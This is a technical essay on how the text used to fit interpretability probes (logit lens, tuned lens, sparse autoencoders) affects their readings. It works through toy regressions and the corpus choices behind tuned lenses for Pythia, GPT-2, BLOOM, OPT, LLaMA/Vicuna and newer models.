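# Choosing the text on which interpretability probes are trained

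## Why a probe depends on the text it was trained on

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers to predict what comes next. Between the first layer and the last, the information the model has computed about the text exists only as long vectors of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often read these vectors with a probe, a much simpler map that turns an internal vector into something a person can inspect, such as a ranked list of words. Many people use "probe" only for a classifier that detects one property, such as part of speech, but the wider sense covers any map that researchers estimate from data to read a model's internal vectors.

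The data for that estimate are the vectors themselves, which researchers collect by running the model over some body of text. Two people who study the same model with the same method but different text can end up with different probes, and so with different readings of the same vector. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two recent models and calls it corpus conditionality. The difference comes from the probes, and a researcher who overlooks that may report it as a fact about the model.

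### Hidden states, lenses and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at every layer. The vector at layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_\ell$. Each layer adds something to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation, which also uses the hidden states at earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (a step called LayerNorm in many models) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

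In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist tried the unembedding on hidden states from the middle of GPT-2, where the model itself never applies it. The post, *interpreting GPT*, named the trick the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The resulting word lists often made sense. Very early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and later layers got closer to the model's final answer. Nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer only adds to the vector, so there is no particular reason for neighbouring layers to use different coordinates. But a model could rotate the vector at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish.

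Something milder than that does go on in real models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for several model families, GPT-Neo and BLOOM among them. The documentation of the accompanying software, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, puts the trouble down to representations that may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. The remedy is a correction for each layer, applied before the unembedding:

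$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ together make up the layer's translator. A map of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is called affine. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only the translator, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(f_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

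where $f_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the network after layer $\ell$ and $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, equal to zero when they coincide. The translator starts as the identity map, which means that an untrained tuned lens is simply the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also apply a weight decay of $10^{-3}$, a small steady pull on the learned weights. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the translator as $h + Wh + b$, with $W$ starting at zero, and in that form it is easy to see where the pull leads: back towards the identity.

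The target at every position is the model's own final distribution, so the loss uses no labels from the text, not even the word that actually came next, and does not measure whether the text is true or well written. The text affects the loss only through the average $\mathbb{E}_x$, by determining which hidden states are included and how much weight each gets.

A sparse autoencoder does a different job. It leaves the vocabulary aside and rewrites a hidden state as a constant plus a few learned directions:

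$$h \approx \hat h = \mu + \sum_i z_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$, together with its activation $z_i$, is a latent, and each latent is meant to correspond to one concept. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than $h$ has coordinates, so some rule must keep most activations at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the top-k version, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Training minimises the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2$, sometimes with further terms, and the average is again over the states that the chosen text produces. He and colleagues instead fit their autoencoder to the rows of the unembedding, which are available without running the model on any text, but a second term in their loss uses final-layer states from English text.

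The logit lens is a useful control because it is the only one of these tools with nothing to fit. Its readings can be poor, but the choice of corpus can't be the cause.

### Three bodies of text

Any use of a fitted probe involves three distributions of text, which are easily confused. The pretraining mixture is the text the model learned from, in the proportions its developers chose. The fitting corpus is the text researchers ran through the finished model to estimate the probe. The reading text is whatever they then apply the probe to, such as test questions or a conversation transcript.

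In the simplest case, the pretraining mixture, the fitting corpus and the reading text all match. The developers have published the training data, and researchers fit a lens on one held-out slice of it and report how well the lens does on another, as Belrose and colleagues did where they could. In other studies, the three differ. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, fits the lenses for every model on the Pile, a large public collection of text, but reads them on images paired with questions, such as whether the image contains a gray sphere. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) fits its tuned lenses on one part of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and takes the prompts to be read from another part. Its fitting corpus and reading text therefore match, but it doesn't use the pretraining mixture.

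A good score on held-out text can mislead. The lenses in the image study were tested on 16.4 million tokens from the Pile's test split, which is a sound check that they had not merely memorised a sample. But this test cannot show whether the Pile was the right source of training text, because the test documents share the training documents' peculiarities. That requires testing the lenses on the text they will be used to read.

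### An affine map over nonlinear layers

The layers after $\ell$ are nonlinear, so no single affine map can reproduce their effect on every input. Training therefore finds the affine map with the smallest average error on the corpus. States that occur often in the corpus have more influence on this map, and states that never occur have none.

Statisticians have studied the same situation in ordinary regression. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) consider data sets that share one true relation between inputs and average response and differ only in where the inputs fall. Their Proposition 4.1 is that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. When the relation is a curve, the fitted line follows whichever stretch of the curve holds most of the data. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) give an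 example in *Assumption Lean Regression*. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different typical levels of education. Straight-line fits to the two groups will have different slopes because the groups lie on different parts of the curve, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the relation between education and income differs by sex. Someone who compares lenses fitted on two corpora could make the same mistake.

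In a toy example, the hidden state is a single number $h$, and the rest of the network computes $\max(0, h)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The lens must be a straight line, fitted by minimizing squared error instead of KL. Corpus A produces the states −1, 0 and 1, for which the true outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so the least-squares lens is $1/3 + h/2$. Corpus B produces the states 1, 2 and 3, for which the network outputs $h$ exactly, so the lens is $h$.

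| Fitting corpus | Lens | Reading at h = 2 (true value 2) | Reading at h = −1 (true value 0) | Mean squared error on A | Mean squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 + h/2 | 1.33 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| B | h | 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 0.37 + 0.8h | 1.97 | −0.43 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| One tenth A, nine tenths B | 0.20 + 0.91h | 2.02 | −0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The network is the same in every row, so when one lens gives 1.33 at $h = 2$ and another gives 2, the difference comes entirely from the fitting corpus. Each pure lens does best on the kind of text it was fitted on. The half-and-half lens falls between the two pure lenses on both corpora.

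Lens B has no error on its own corpus and would have none on held-out text of the same kind, yet its reading at $h = -1$ is the worst in the table. Buja and colleagues point out that a linear fit looks better over a narrow range of inputs, because most curves are nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A low loss on a narrow corpus is therefore weak evidence that the lens has captured what the later layers do.

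The last row shows the effect on rare text. Suppose the model's pretraining mixture was one tenth A and nine tenths B, and a researcher trains the lens on exactly that mixture. The lens is then the best possible one on average over the mixture, but at $h = -1$ it gives −0.71, much closer to the value from the lens trained without corpus A than to the value from the lens trained on A. Matching the mixture gives each kind of text influence in proportion to its share, so text with a small share gets a poor lens even though it was included in the training.

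Real lenses minimise KL rather than the squared error used in the toy example, and the difference matters somewhat. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the regression result to other kinds of fit by defining a fit as well specified, for a given relation between input and response, if it is the same for every acceptable distribution of inputs. By that definition, a tuned lens would be well specified only if its translator could stand in for the later layers whatever the distribution of states, and there is little reason to expect that in the middle of a deep network.

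The toy example also leaves out context. In a transformer, the final output at one position depends on the hidden states at earlier positions too, but the lens uses only one state. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes, from a shift in the response that goes with a given input. Both can occur even when the model is frozen. If legal documents and chat logs surround similar states with different contexts, the average final output for those states can differ, and that would change the best lens even if the later layers were much closer to linear.

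Belrose and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how fast a translator degrades when its inputs change. They took translators trained for one layer of EleutherAI's Pythia 12B and applied them to other layers. The less similar the two layers' hidden states were in covariance (how their coordinates vary together), the more the loss increased, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the increase in loss. This is not a clean test of a change of text, because moving to another layer also changes what the translator has to approximate. But the result is consistent with a translator that works on hidden states close to those it was trained on and gets worse as they become less similar.

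A sparse autoencoder's loss is also averaged over its training text, and this determines which patterns get a latent. The dictionary is finite, and only $k$ latents can be active at a time. Giving a latent to a pattern found on one token in a million lowers the loss one ten-thousandth as much as giving it to an equally large pattern found on one token in a hundred. The model can therefore represent a concept that has no latent because it was rare in the autoencoder's training text.

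### Directions that hardly vary in the corpus

The next problem would arise even if the later layers were exactly affine. A regression has a unique solution only if the inputs vary in every direction. Berk and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that the second-moment matrix of the inputs have full rank. The only other condition they need for the best linear fit to be well defined is that second moments exist.

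Suppose one coordinate $u$ of the hidden state equals 5 on every token of the fitting corpus, and the lens has to produce 10 from it using a weight $a$ and a constant $b$. Any $a$ and $b$ that satisfy $5a + b = 10$ will work, including $a = 2, b = 0$; $a = 1, b = 5$; and $a = 0, b = 10$. These three solutions give identical outputs on the fitting corpus, but if $u$ equals 1 in the reading text, they give 2, 6 and 10.

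Which of these solutions the lens learns depends on how it is trained, because the corpus does not single one out. Gradient descent from the identity map ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) ends near $a = 1.96$ and $b = 0.19$, which gives a reading of 2.15 when $u = 1$. Weight decay towards the identity favours the same solution. A tuned lens's reading in a direction that the corpus does not constrain therefore depends a good deal on the lens's starting point, yet it has the same format and apparent confidence as a reading based on data.

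Directions that are exactly constant must be rare, but nearly constant ones cause a similar problem. The corpus does determine a single best answer for them, but the loss is so flat around it that training may stop some distance away. A translator for GPT-2's 1,600-dimensional states has about 2.6 million weights, and English news text presumably does little to determine the ones that matter for Python or Korean. Belrose and colleagues describe a related problem with deleting a direction from a hidden state. A probe may use a direction that is always large and almost never changes as an implicit constant term, even though it holds no information about the input. Setting that direction to zero breaks the probe, which makes it look as if the direction stored something important. Their experiments avoid this by replacing the direction with its average over a data set, but the result then depends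 on which data set is chosen.

Sparse autoencoders have a version of this problem that the usual statistics can hide. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which up to 99.9 percent of the variance of the hidden states lies along a single direction. In such a model, an autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well scores almost perfectly. One of theirs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. That error adds very little to a loss averaged over everything, though presumably most of what distinguishes one text from another lies in that remaining variance.

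Another problem is that there is no unique way to build the dominant direction from sparse pieces. Autoencoders from separate training runs built it from different latents. Of the 50 most important latents in one run, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

That result bears on any comparison between corpora, because separate runs differ even when the corpus is the same. Paulo and Belrose had already shown this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Some latents recur from one random seed to the next, while others, called orphans, have no counterpart but are often quite interpretable. A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out when two runs should agree as data accumulates. Its conditions include a common population weighting and a dictionary that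 the data determine uniquely. Changing the corpus breaks the weighting condition, and the experiments on seeds suggest that uniqueness often fails even without that change. The baseline for disagreement between autoencoders from two corpora is therefore the disagreement between two autoencoders from the same corpus. Without that baseline, differences caused by the seed may be attributed to the corpus.

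### The bias term and the corpus's average

The constant $b_\ell$ in the tuned lens captures the average properties of the corpus, most obviously that some tokens are more common than others.

Belrose and colleagues define bias in a lens as follows. Take a data set $D$. Average the model's final probability for a vocabulary item $v$ over all positions in all the texts, and call the result $p(v)$. Do the same with the lens at layer $\ell$ to get $q_\ell(v)$. The lens is unbiased if the two agree for every item (their Equation 6):

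$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,[q_\ell(v|x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,[p(v|x)] \quad \text{for all } v$$

In practice the two averages never agree exactly, so the amount of bias is measured by the KL divergence between them. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, it is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens has far less bias than the logit lens.

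The data set $D$ is part of the definition of bias, so a lens can be biased only relative to some body of text. Training reduces its bias relative to the fitting corpus. To see why, suppose the lens had a free constant for each token, added directly to that token's logit. The derivative of the KL loss with respect to the constant for $v$ is the average of $q_\ell(v) - p(v)$ over the fitting corpus, which must be zero at the minimum. This is Equation 6 with the fitting corpus as $D$. The actual $b_\ell$ has fewer parameters (1,600 in the GPT-2 example, for 50,257 tokens) and acts before the normalisation, so it can only approximate this result on the fitting corpus.

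In the toy case, the least-squares constant likewise makes lens A's average over corpus A exactly correct, at 1/3. Over corpus B, lens A averages 1.33, while the true mean is 2. The lens is therefore unbiased on corpus A and biased on corpus B, although neither the lens nor the network has changed.

This probably matters most in early layers. When a hidden state holds little information about the next token, the lens that minimises the loss will output something close to the average token distribution of the corpus it was fitted on. A reader who sees common web words at layer 3 may take them for the model's first prediction, when they largely reflect word frequencies in that corpus. This does little harm on similar text, where common web words are reasonable predictions, but it is misleading on source code or a language the corpus lacked.

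A sparse autoencoder has its own constant, the $\mu$ in the formula above, which in He and colleagues' version is the mean of the vectors they fit. When the vectors are hidden states and a text's average state lies far from $\mu$, the autoencoder must use some of its latents to cover the distance. Because at most $k$ latents can be active, fewer are left for anything else. The Jacobian lens, a more recent design, also depends on text through averaging, because its map is an average derivative over a corpus.

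### Matching the pretraining data or the reading text

If the fitting corpus leaves its mark on the probe, the obvious advice is to match it to something. There are two candidates.

One reason to train a probe on text from the pretraining mixture is that pretraining adjusted the model's later layers to use the states this mixture produces. A corpus drawn from the mixture therefore covers the states the model was trained to produce, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred during pretraining. The mixture is also broad, and a corpus that includes code, recipes and court judgments is less likely to leave flat directions, along which the states don't vary. Finally, one probe can serve many purposes, which makes readings from different studies comparable.

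*FaithfulSAE* (2025) makes a more specific claim about sparse autoencoders. It notes that autoencoders trained on unsuitable data often capture artifacts of the data set, and proposes that much of their unreliability comes from text that is out of distribution for the model, meaning text absent from pretraining or too complex for the model to handle. This hypothesis still needs testing, and there is reason for caution because autoencoders trained on identical text with different seeds can disagree.

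The last row of the table counts against copying the pretraining mixture. A faithful copy consists mostly of common text, but safety researchers are often interested in text that was rare in pretraining or absent from it. Many developers also do not disclose their mixtures. Most models that people talk to were trained further on conversations, so the pretraining mixture was not the last text to shape them.

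The argument for fitting a probe on the reading text is that the probe should be accurate where people use it. In every calculation above, an affine map is most accurate, on average, over the states it was fitted to. By this argument, a probe used to study BoolQ questions should be fitted on BoolQ questions.

I'd be wary of expecting too much from it.

Matching the training text made little difference in *Surrogate Fidelity*, where tuned lenses led to about the same results as the plain logit lens, though that check used a single seed and is described as exploratory. Matched text also cannot make up for a probe whose form is unsuited to the task. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses only on visual token positions, about 1.15 million of them, to read visual tokens. Compared with the logit lens, the share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points on one pair of models and fell on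 the other three pairs.

A narrow corpus also has the faults of corpus B. The fit looks excellent, the training data varies little along more directions, and the researcher gets no warning when the lens is applied to text unlike the corpus. It also makes comparisons harder. If a researcher fits one lens on chat and another on code, then finds that the model reaches its answer earlier in chat, the difference may come from the hidden states or from the lenses, and the two readings alone can't show which. Using a single lens for both would remove the difference between lenses, although its errors could still be larger on one kind of text than on the other.

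How accurate a probe's readings must be depends on how a study uses them. Belrose and colleagues used tuned lenses to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions slipped into a model's input. Their detectors learned the pattern of lens readings across layers on normal prompts and flagged departures from it, with perfect or near-perfect results on five of nine tasks. Such a detector can work even if the lens is somewhat wrong about both normal and injected prompts, as long as its readings for the two still differ. A claim about which word the model was predicting at layer 20 requires a more accurate lens, because the reading itself is the evidence.

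## The original tuned lens and its four sources of text

Belrose and colleagues (2023) matched the text used to fit the tuned lens to the model's pretraining data. Where they could, they trained the translators on one slice of the model's own validation set, which is text that developers hold back from pretraining to test the model, and evaluated them on a separate slice. They had no access to such a set for several models, so their paper uses four sources of text in total.

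| Models | Pretraining data | Fitting corpus for the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-Neo | The Pile | The Pile's validation set |
| GPT-2, BLOOM | WebText for GPT-2, ROOTS for BLOOM | The Pile's validation set, as a substitute |
| OPT | A private mixture of public sources | OPT's own validation set |
| LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it | Meta's mixture for LLaMA | RedPajama, an open replication of that mixture |

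In the first row, the text for the lens comes from the same collection as the model's training data. Gao, Biderman and colleagues describe this collection in *The Pile*. It holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, medical papers, court opinions, program code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They estimate that 97.4 percent of it is English. EleutherAI published the collection with separate validation and test sets, each a uniform random sample of 0.1 percent, so anyone could fit a lens for Pythia on text with the same proportions as Pythia's training data.

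### The recipe

Belrose and colleagues train a lens for 250 steps of gradient descent, averaging the loss over $2^{18}$ (262,144) tokens at each step, for a total of about 65.5 million tokens. They join the documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly. They evaluate the lens on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

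Gao and colleagues put the Pile's validation set at over 1 GiB and count 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte, so it holds at least 315 million tokens. Training and evaluation together use about a quarter of that. The Enron emails, one of the rarer sources, make up 0.14 percent of the Pile by weight, or roughly 90,000 of the 65.5 million training tokens.

Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses*, the instructions for the accompanying library, passes the recipe on to users. It has them download the Pile's validation set for training and its test set for evaluation, with a Pythia model as the example. Anyone who wants to share a lens through the project must also state which data set they trained it on. This rule is sensible because the weights file alone doesn't show which corpus was used.

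### Why held-out text

Belrose and colleagues don't explain why they preferred validation text to training text, but one of their examples suggests a reason. They applied the lens for Pythia 12B to the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After the words "It was the best of times", the lens gave very confident predictions from early layers onwards. They take this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the passage.

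When a model reproduces a memorised passage, its final distribution puts almost all the probability on one token, and the intermediate states may already point to that token. On new text, the model spreads its probability over several plausible continuations. A translator fitted mostly on memorised text would learn the relation between states and outputs that holds during recall, and could be overconfident on other text. The evaluation would not reveal this if it also used memorised text.

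Holding text back reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues warn that some documents may appear in more than one split of the Pile despite their efforts to remove duplicates. *OPT* (2022), the paper on Meta's family of openly released models, calls the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents". Famous passages such as the Dickens opening also appear in quotations across the web, so a model can memorize them even if it wasn't trained on the page in the validation set.

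### GPT-2 and the Pile

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building it from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes). Cleaning left about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They removed Wikipedia to avoid overlap with common test sets, and according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the cleaning also removed pages that were not in English.

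The Pile is broader. Almost half of it by weight is papers and abstracts, code, court opinions, patents, and technical questions and answers. Gao and colleagues report two sets of scores that give some idea of how unfamiliar this material was to GPT-2. One set comes from GPT-2's largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the other from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that they trained on about 40 GB of the Pile. The scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

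| Part of the Pile | Share by weight | GPT-2 | Model trained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web crawl | 18.1% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10.0% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Books3 | 12.1% | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 14.4% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 6.1% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| GitHub (code) | 7.6% | 1.65 | 0.56 |
| EuroParl (European Parliament proceedings) | 0.7% | 1.77 | 1.12 |

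GPT-2 is slightly ahead on web pages and books and far behind on code and the multilingual proceedings. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their data and the GitHub scores are erratic. For example, a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters scores 1.32 on GitHub, better than the version four times its size. But the overall pattern is what one would expect from a model trained on popular English web pages.

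GPT-2's poor predictions on code are not a problem in themselves, since the lens only has to reproduce GPT-2's predictions. But a large share of the hidden states used to train the translators came from kinds of text that were rare or absent in GPT-2's training data. On an ordinary news article, the lens's early-layer predictions could also favour tokens that are common in the Pile's code and mathematical markup but rare in news. An evaluation on the Pile would not reveal this.

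I doubt the damage was large. Web pages make up 28 percent of the Pile, so the lens gets about 18 million tokens of text much like WebText. But closer substitutes existed. OpenWebText2 describes one, OpenWebTextCorpus, an open reproduction of WebText with 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, nearly the same size as the original.

Some of GPT-2's held-out text was also public, because OpenAI had released 250,000 documents from the WebText test set for research on detecting machine-written text. *OpenGPT-2*, a post about replicating the model, reports that these documents run from 40 to 1,024 tokens each. The lens recipe needs about 82 million tokens for training and evaluation, which the release would supply if its documents averaged 328 tokens, so it may well have been large enough. Belrose and colleagues write that GPT-2 has no publicly available validation set. This is true of the full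 set, but they don't report trying the partial one.

### BLOOM and the Pile

BLOOM has the opposite mismatch, because the fitting corpus is much narrower than the pretraining data. BigScience intended the model to be multilingual, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports 1.61 terabytes of training text from 498 data sets. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, document 46 human languages and 13 programming languages in that text. English has the largest share at 30.03 percent, followed by Simplified Chinese at 16.16, French at 12.9, Spanish at 10.85, Portuguese at 4.91 and Arabic at 4.6.

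If 2.6 percent of the Pile is in languages other than English, the standard recipe trains a lens on about 1.7 million non-English tokens, spread across all those languages. The 2.6 percent is uncertain, since Gao and colleagues warn that their language detector is unreliable for rare languages. Some of the non-English text comes from EuroParl, which covers 21 European languages but not Chinese or Arabic.

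The substitution looks reasonable for English. Laurençon and colleagues compared corpora through their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer built from one corpus needs more tokens per byte on text unlike that corpus. By this measure, BLOOM's tokenizer and one built from the Pile ranked the English parts of ROOTS in a very similar order. A few parts, such as forums about foreign languages, fitted ROOTS but not the Pile.

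A BLOOM lens trained on the Pile is hard to interpret on Arabic or Chinese prompts. BLOOM's vocabulary has over 250,000 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-2's, and many of them exist for languages that the Pile barely contains. The model's final distribution rarely favours those tokens on Pile text, so the translator gets almost no training in mapping a middle-layer state to an Arabic word. If the lens then shows English words at the middle layers of an Arabic prompt, the model may have been representing the answer in a form close to English, or the translator may have mapped an unfamiliar state to the nearest output it was trained to produce, and the reading looks the same in both cases.

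Belrose and colleagues report much lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the next token) for the tuned lens than for the logit lens on BLOOM. They say they evaluated every model on its own pretraining validation set, but they also say that BLOOM has no public one, so they presumably used the Pile again. If so, the result holds for English but is little evidence about most of BLOOM's languages. Their plots also cannot show whether BLOOM's predictions form earlier or later in the network than Pythia's, because Pythia's lens used text from its model's own pretraining corpus, while BLOOM's used a substitute.

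BigScience released a large part of ROOTS to people who agreed to its ethical charter. This was training text, so using it would have meant giving up the rule about held-out data. I think that would have been the better choice for a lens meant to work across many languages. The BigScience team had filtered out many duplicates, which reduces how much a model memorises, whereas adding held-out English can't make up for having almost no Chinese in the lens's corpus.

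### OPT's private validation set

Meta did not publish OPT's validation set either, but a member of the OPT team helped Belrose and colleagues train a lens on it. *OPT* describes a pretraining corpus of about 180 billion tokens that combines books, stories and news, Reddit discussions and a selection from the Pile. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on a later open corpus, lists the eight parts of the Pile that Meta kept, including the web pages, patents, film subtitles and Wikipedia. Meta left out the rest after some of it caused sudden jumps in the gradients of a model with a billion parameters.

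Those eight parts make up 39 percent of the Pile by Gao and colleagues' weights. A lens for OPT fitted on the whole Pile would have drawn about 61 percent of its training text from sources that Meta had excluded, including GitHub and PubMed Central, and none from Reddit threads. The Pile may therefore be a poor match even for a model that was partly trained on it.

Outsiders can download the finished lens, but they can't refit it with another seed or measure it on the text it was trained on.

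### RedPajama as a copy of LLaMA's data

Meta described LLaMA's training data in a technical report but did not release the data. The company Together led an effort to rebuild it from that description, and *RedPajama* (2024) reports that the result has 1.2 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 87 percent of it, with smaller amounts of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and technical questions and answers. The Pile's share of web pages is less than a third as large, so the two corpora would weight a lens's errors very differently.

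The description of LLaMA's training data had gaps, and the replicators had to guess how to fill them. When they trained models on their copy, the 3-billion-parameter model did well, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell short of the LLaMA model of the same size. They attribute this partly to the numerical precision they had to use, and add that the description may have lacked some important details. This shortfall matters less for a lens than for a language model, since the lens only needs states in about the right proportions. It matters more that RedPajama copies LLaMA's training sources. LLaMA had presumably seen many of the same documents, so a lens fitted on a sample of RedPajama has matched text but not properly held-out text.

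### From LLaMA to Vicuna

Belrose and colleagues trained lenses on a sample of RedPajama to test whether a lens still works after its model is fine-tuned. They compared two lenses on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. The first combined translators trained on LLaMA's hidden states with Vicuna's unembedding. The second used translators trained on Vicuna's own hidden states.

Belrose and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each lens's output and Vicuna's final output at every layer, on two kinds of text. On RedPajama, the transferred lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On the test set of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, the lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens also did much better than the logit lens. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations the lens uses,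 and that people seldom need to train new lenses for fine-tuned models.

At the Pile's rate of GPT-2 tokens per byte, 0.3 bits per byte is about one bit per token. For comparison, GPT-2's entire loss on filtered web pages is only 0.94 bits per byte. The 0.3 figure is for the worst layer, so it is an upper limit rather than a typical value. Still, a researcher who wants to know exactly what Vicuna predicts at that layer would have good reason to train a new lens.

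The dialogue result doesn't show whether the fitting corpus matters. Both lenses worked on conversations, but the experiment varies the model that supplied the states and the text being read, while both lenses are fitted on RedPajama. If web text is a bad corpus for fitting a lens that reads conversations, both lenses have the same defect, and comparing them can't reveal it.

The toy network from the previous section, which computes $\max(0, h)$, makes this concrete. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies its output by 1.1. On corpus B, which has only positive states, the lens fitted to the original network is $h$ and the lens fitted to the fine-tuned network is $1.1h$. Now use both to read the fine-tuned network:

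| Lens | Mean squared error on B | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, fitted on B | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned network, fitted on B | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned network, fitted on A | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The first two rows alone suggest that the transferred lens does slightly worse on B and no worse on A. Belrose and colleagues found this pattern, with RedPajama in place of B and the conversations in place of A. The third row shows how much better a lens for A could have been. It is unknown whether the same is true of Vicuna. Finding out would require a third lens, trained on Vicuna's states from conversations and tested on other conversations.

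Vicuna is also only one chat model, from 2023, and heavier fine-tuning could move the hidden states further from those of the base model.

### Tests away from the fitting corpus

The other experiments by Belrose and colleagues apply lenses to text unlike their training text. One measures prediction depth, the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. They used Pythia 12B's tuned lens to measure the prediction depth of each question in 11 multiple-choice tasks, then compared it with how late in pretraining the model had settled on its answer. The rank correlation was positive on every task, from 0.16 to 0.66, and higher than with the logit lens on 8 of the 11. So a lens fitted on the Pile still picks up information about exam-style questions. They also applied the Pile-fitted lens for the smallest BLOOM model to classification tasks with misleading examples in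 the prompt. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found for other models. The task they plot is in English, so it doesn't answer the question about BLOOM's other languages.

As with detecting prompt injections, a lens can do well here even if it is somewhat wrong about each question. Neither experiment includes a second lens fitted on the task's own text.

Later work has mostly tested on held-out text from the same source as the training text. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its tuned lenses on 226 million tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned-up version of RedPajama, and finds that validation loss follows training loss. It concludes that the lenses generalise beyond the training corpus, but the validation set also comes from SlimPajama, so the result applies only to new documents from the same six sources. The Pile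 test in *What do your logits know?* has the same limitation.

A direct test would hold the model and the hidden state fixed and change only the fitting corpus, as He and colleagues did in 2026.

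## Eleven tuned lenses for models with open and undisclosed data

Anyone can now attempt such a test on four recent models. *Tuned Lenses*, a 2026 collection by chutommy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains eleven tuned lenses. Each model has two or three, fitted on different corpora.

| Model | Corpus of the lens labelled "matched" | Corpora of the other lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Dolmino | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile |
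| Mistral 7B v0.3 | SlimPajama-6B | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile |
| Gemma 2 9B | A blend of FineWeb-Edu, code and mathematics | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile |
| Qwen3 8B | None | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile |

The word "matched" comes from the labels on the evaluation plots. Each lens has its own plot, but the collection's page has no table of results or numerical comparison between corpora. The collection is therefore evidence of how a practitioner chooses a corpus for fitting lenses when developers disclose different amounts about their data, but not of how much that choice changes the lenses' readings.

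### One stage of Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3 should be the easiest of the four models to match, because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data. chutommy describes Dolmino as the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, but the developers use that name for the midtraining mix. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, divide the base model's training into three stages. They first pretrained it on about 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix. Midtraining, a shorter stage meant to improve particular skills, used 100 billion tokens of Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix. The last stage taught the model to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens of Dolma 3 Longmino Mix for the 7B model. Dolmino thus supplied about 1.6 percent of the tokens, and its composition is very different from that of the pretraining data.

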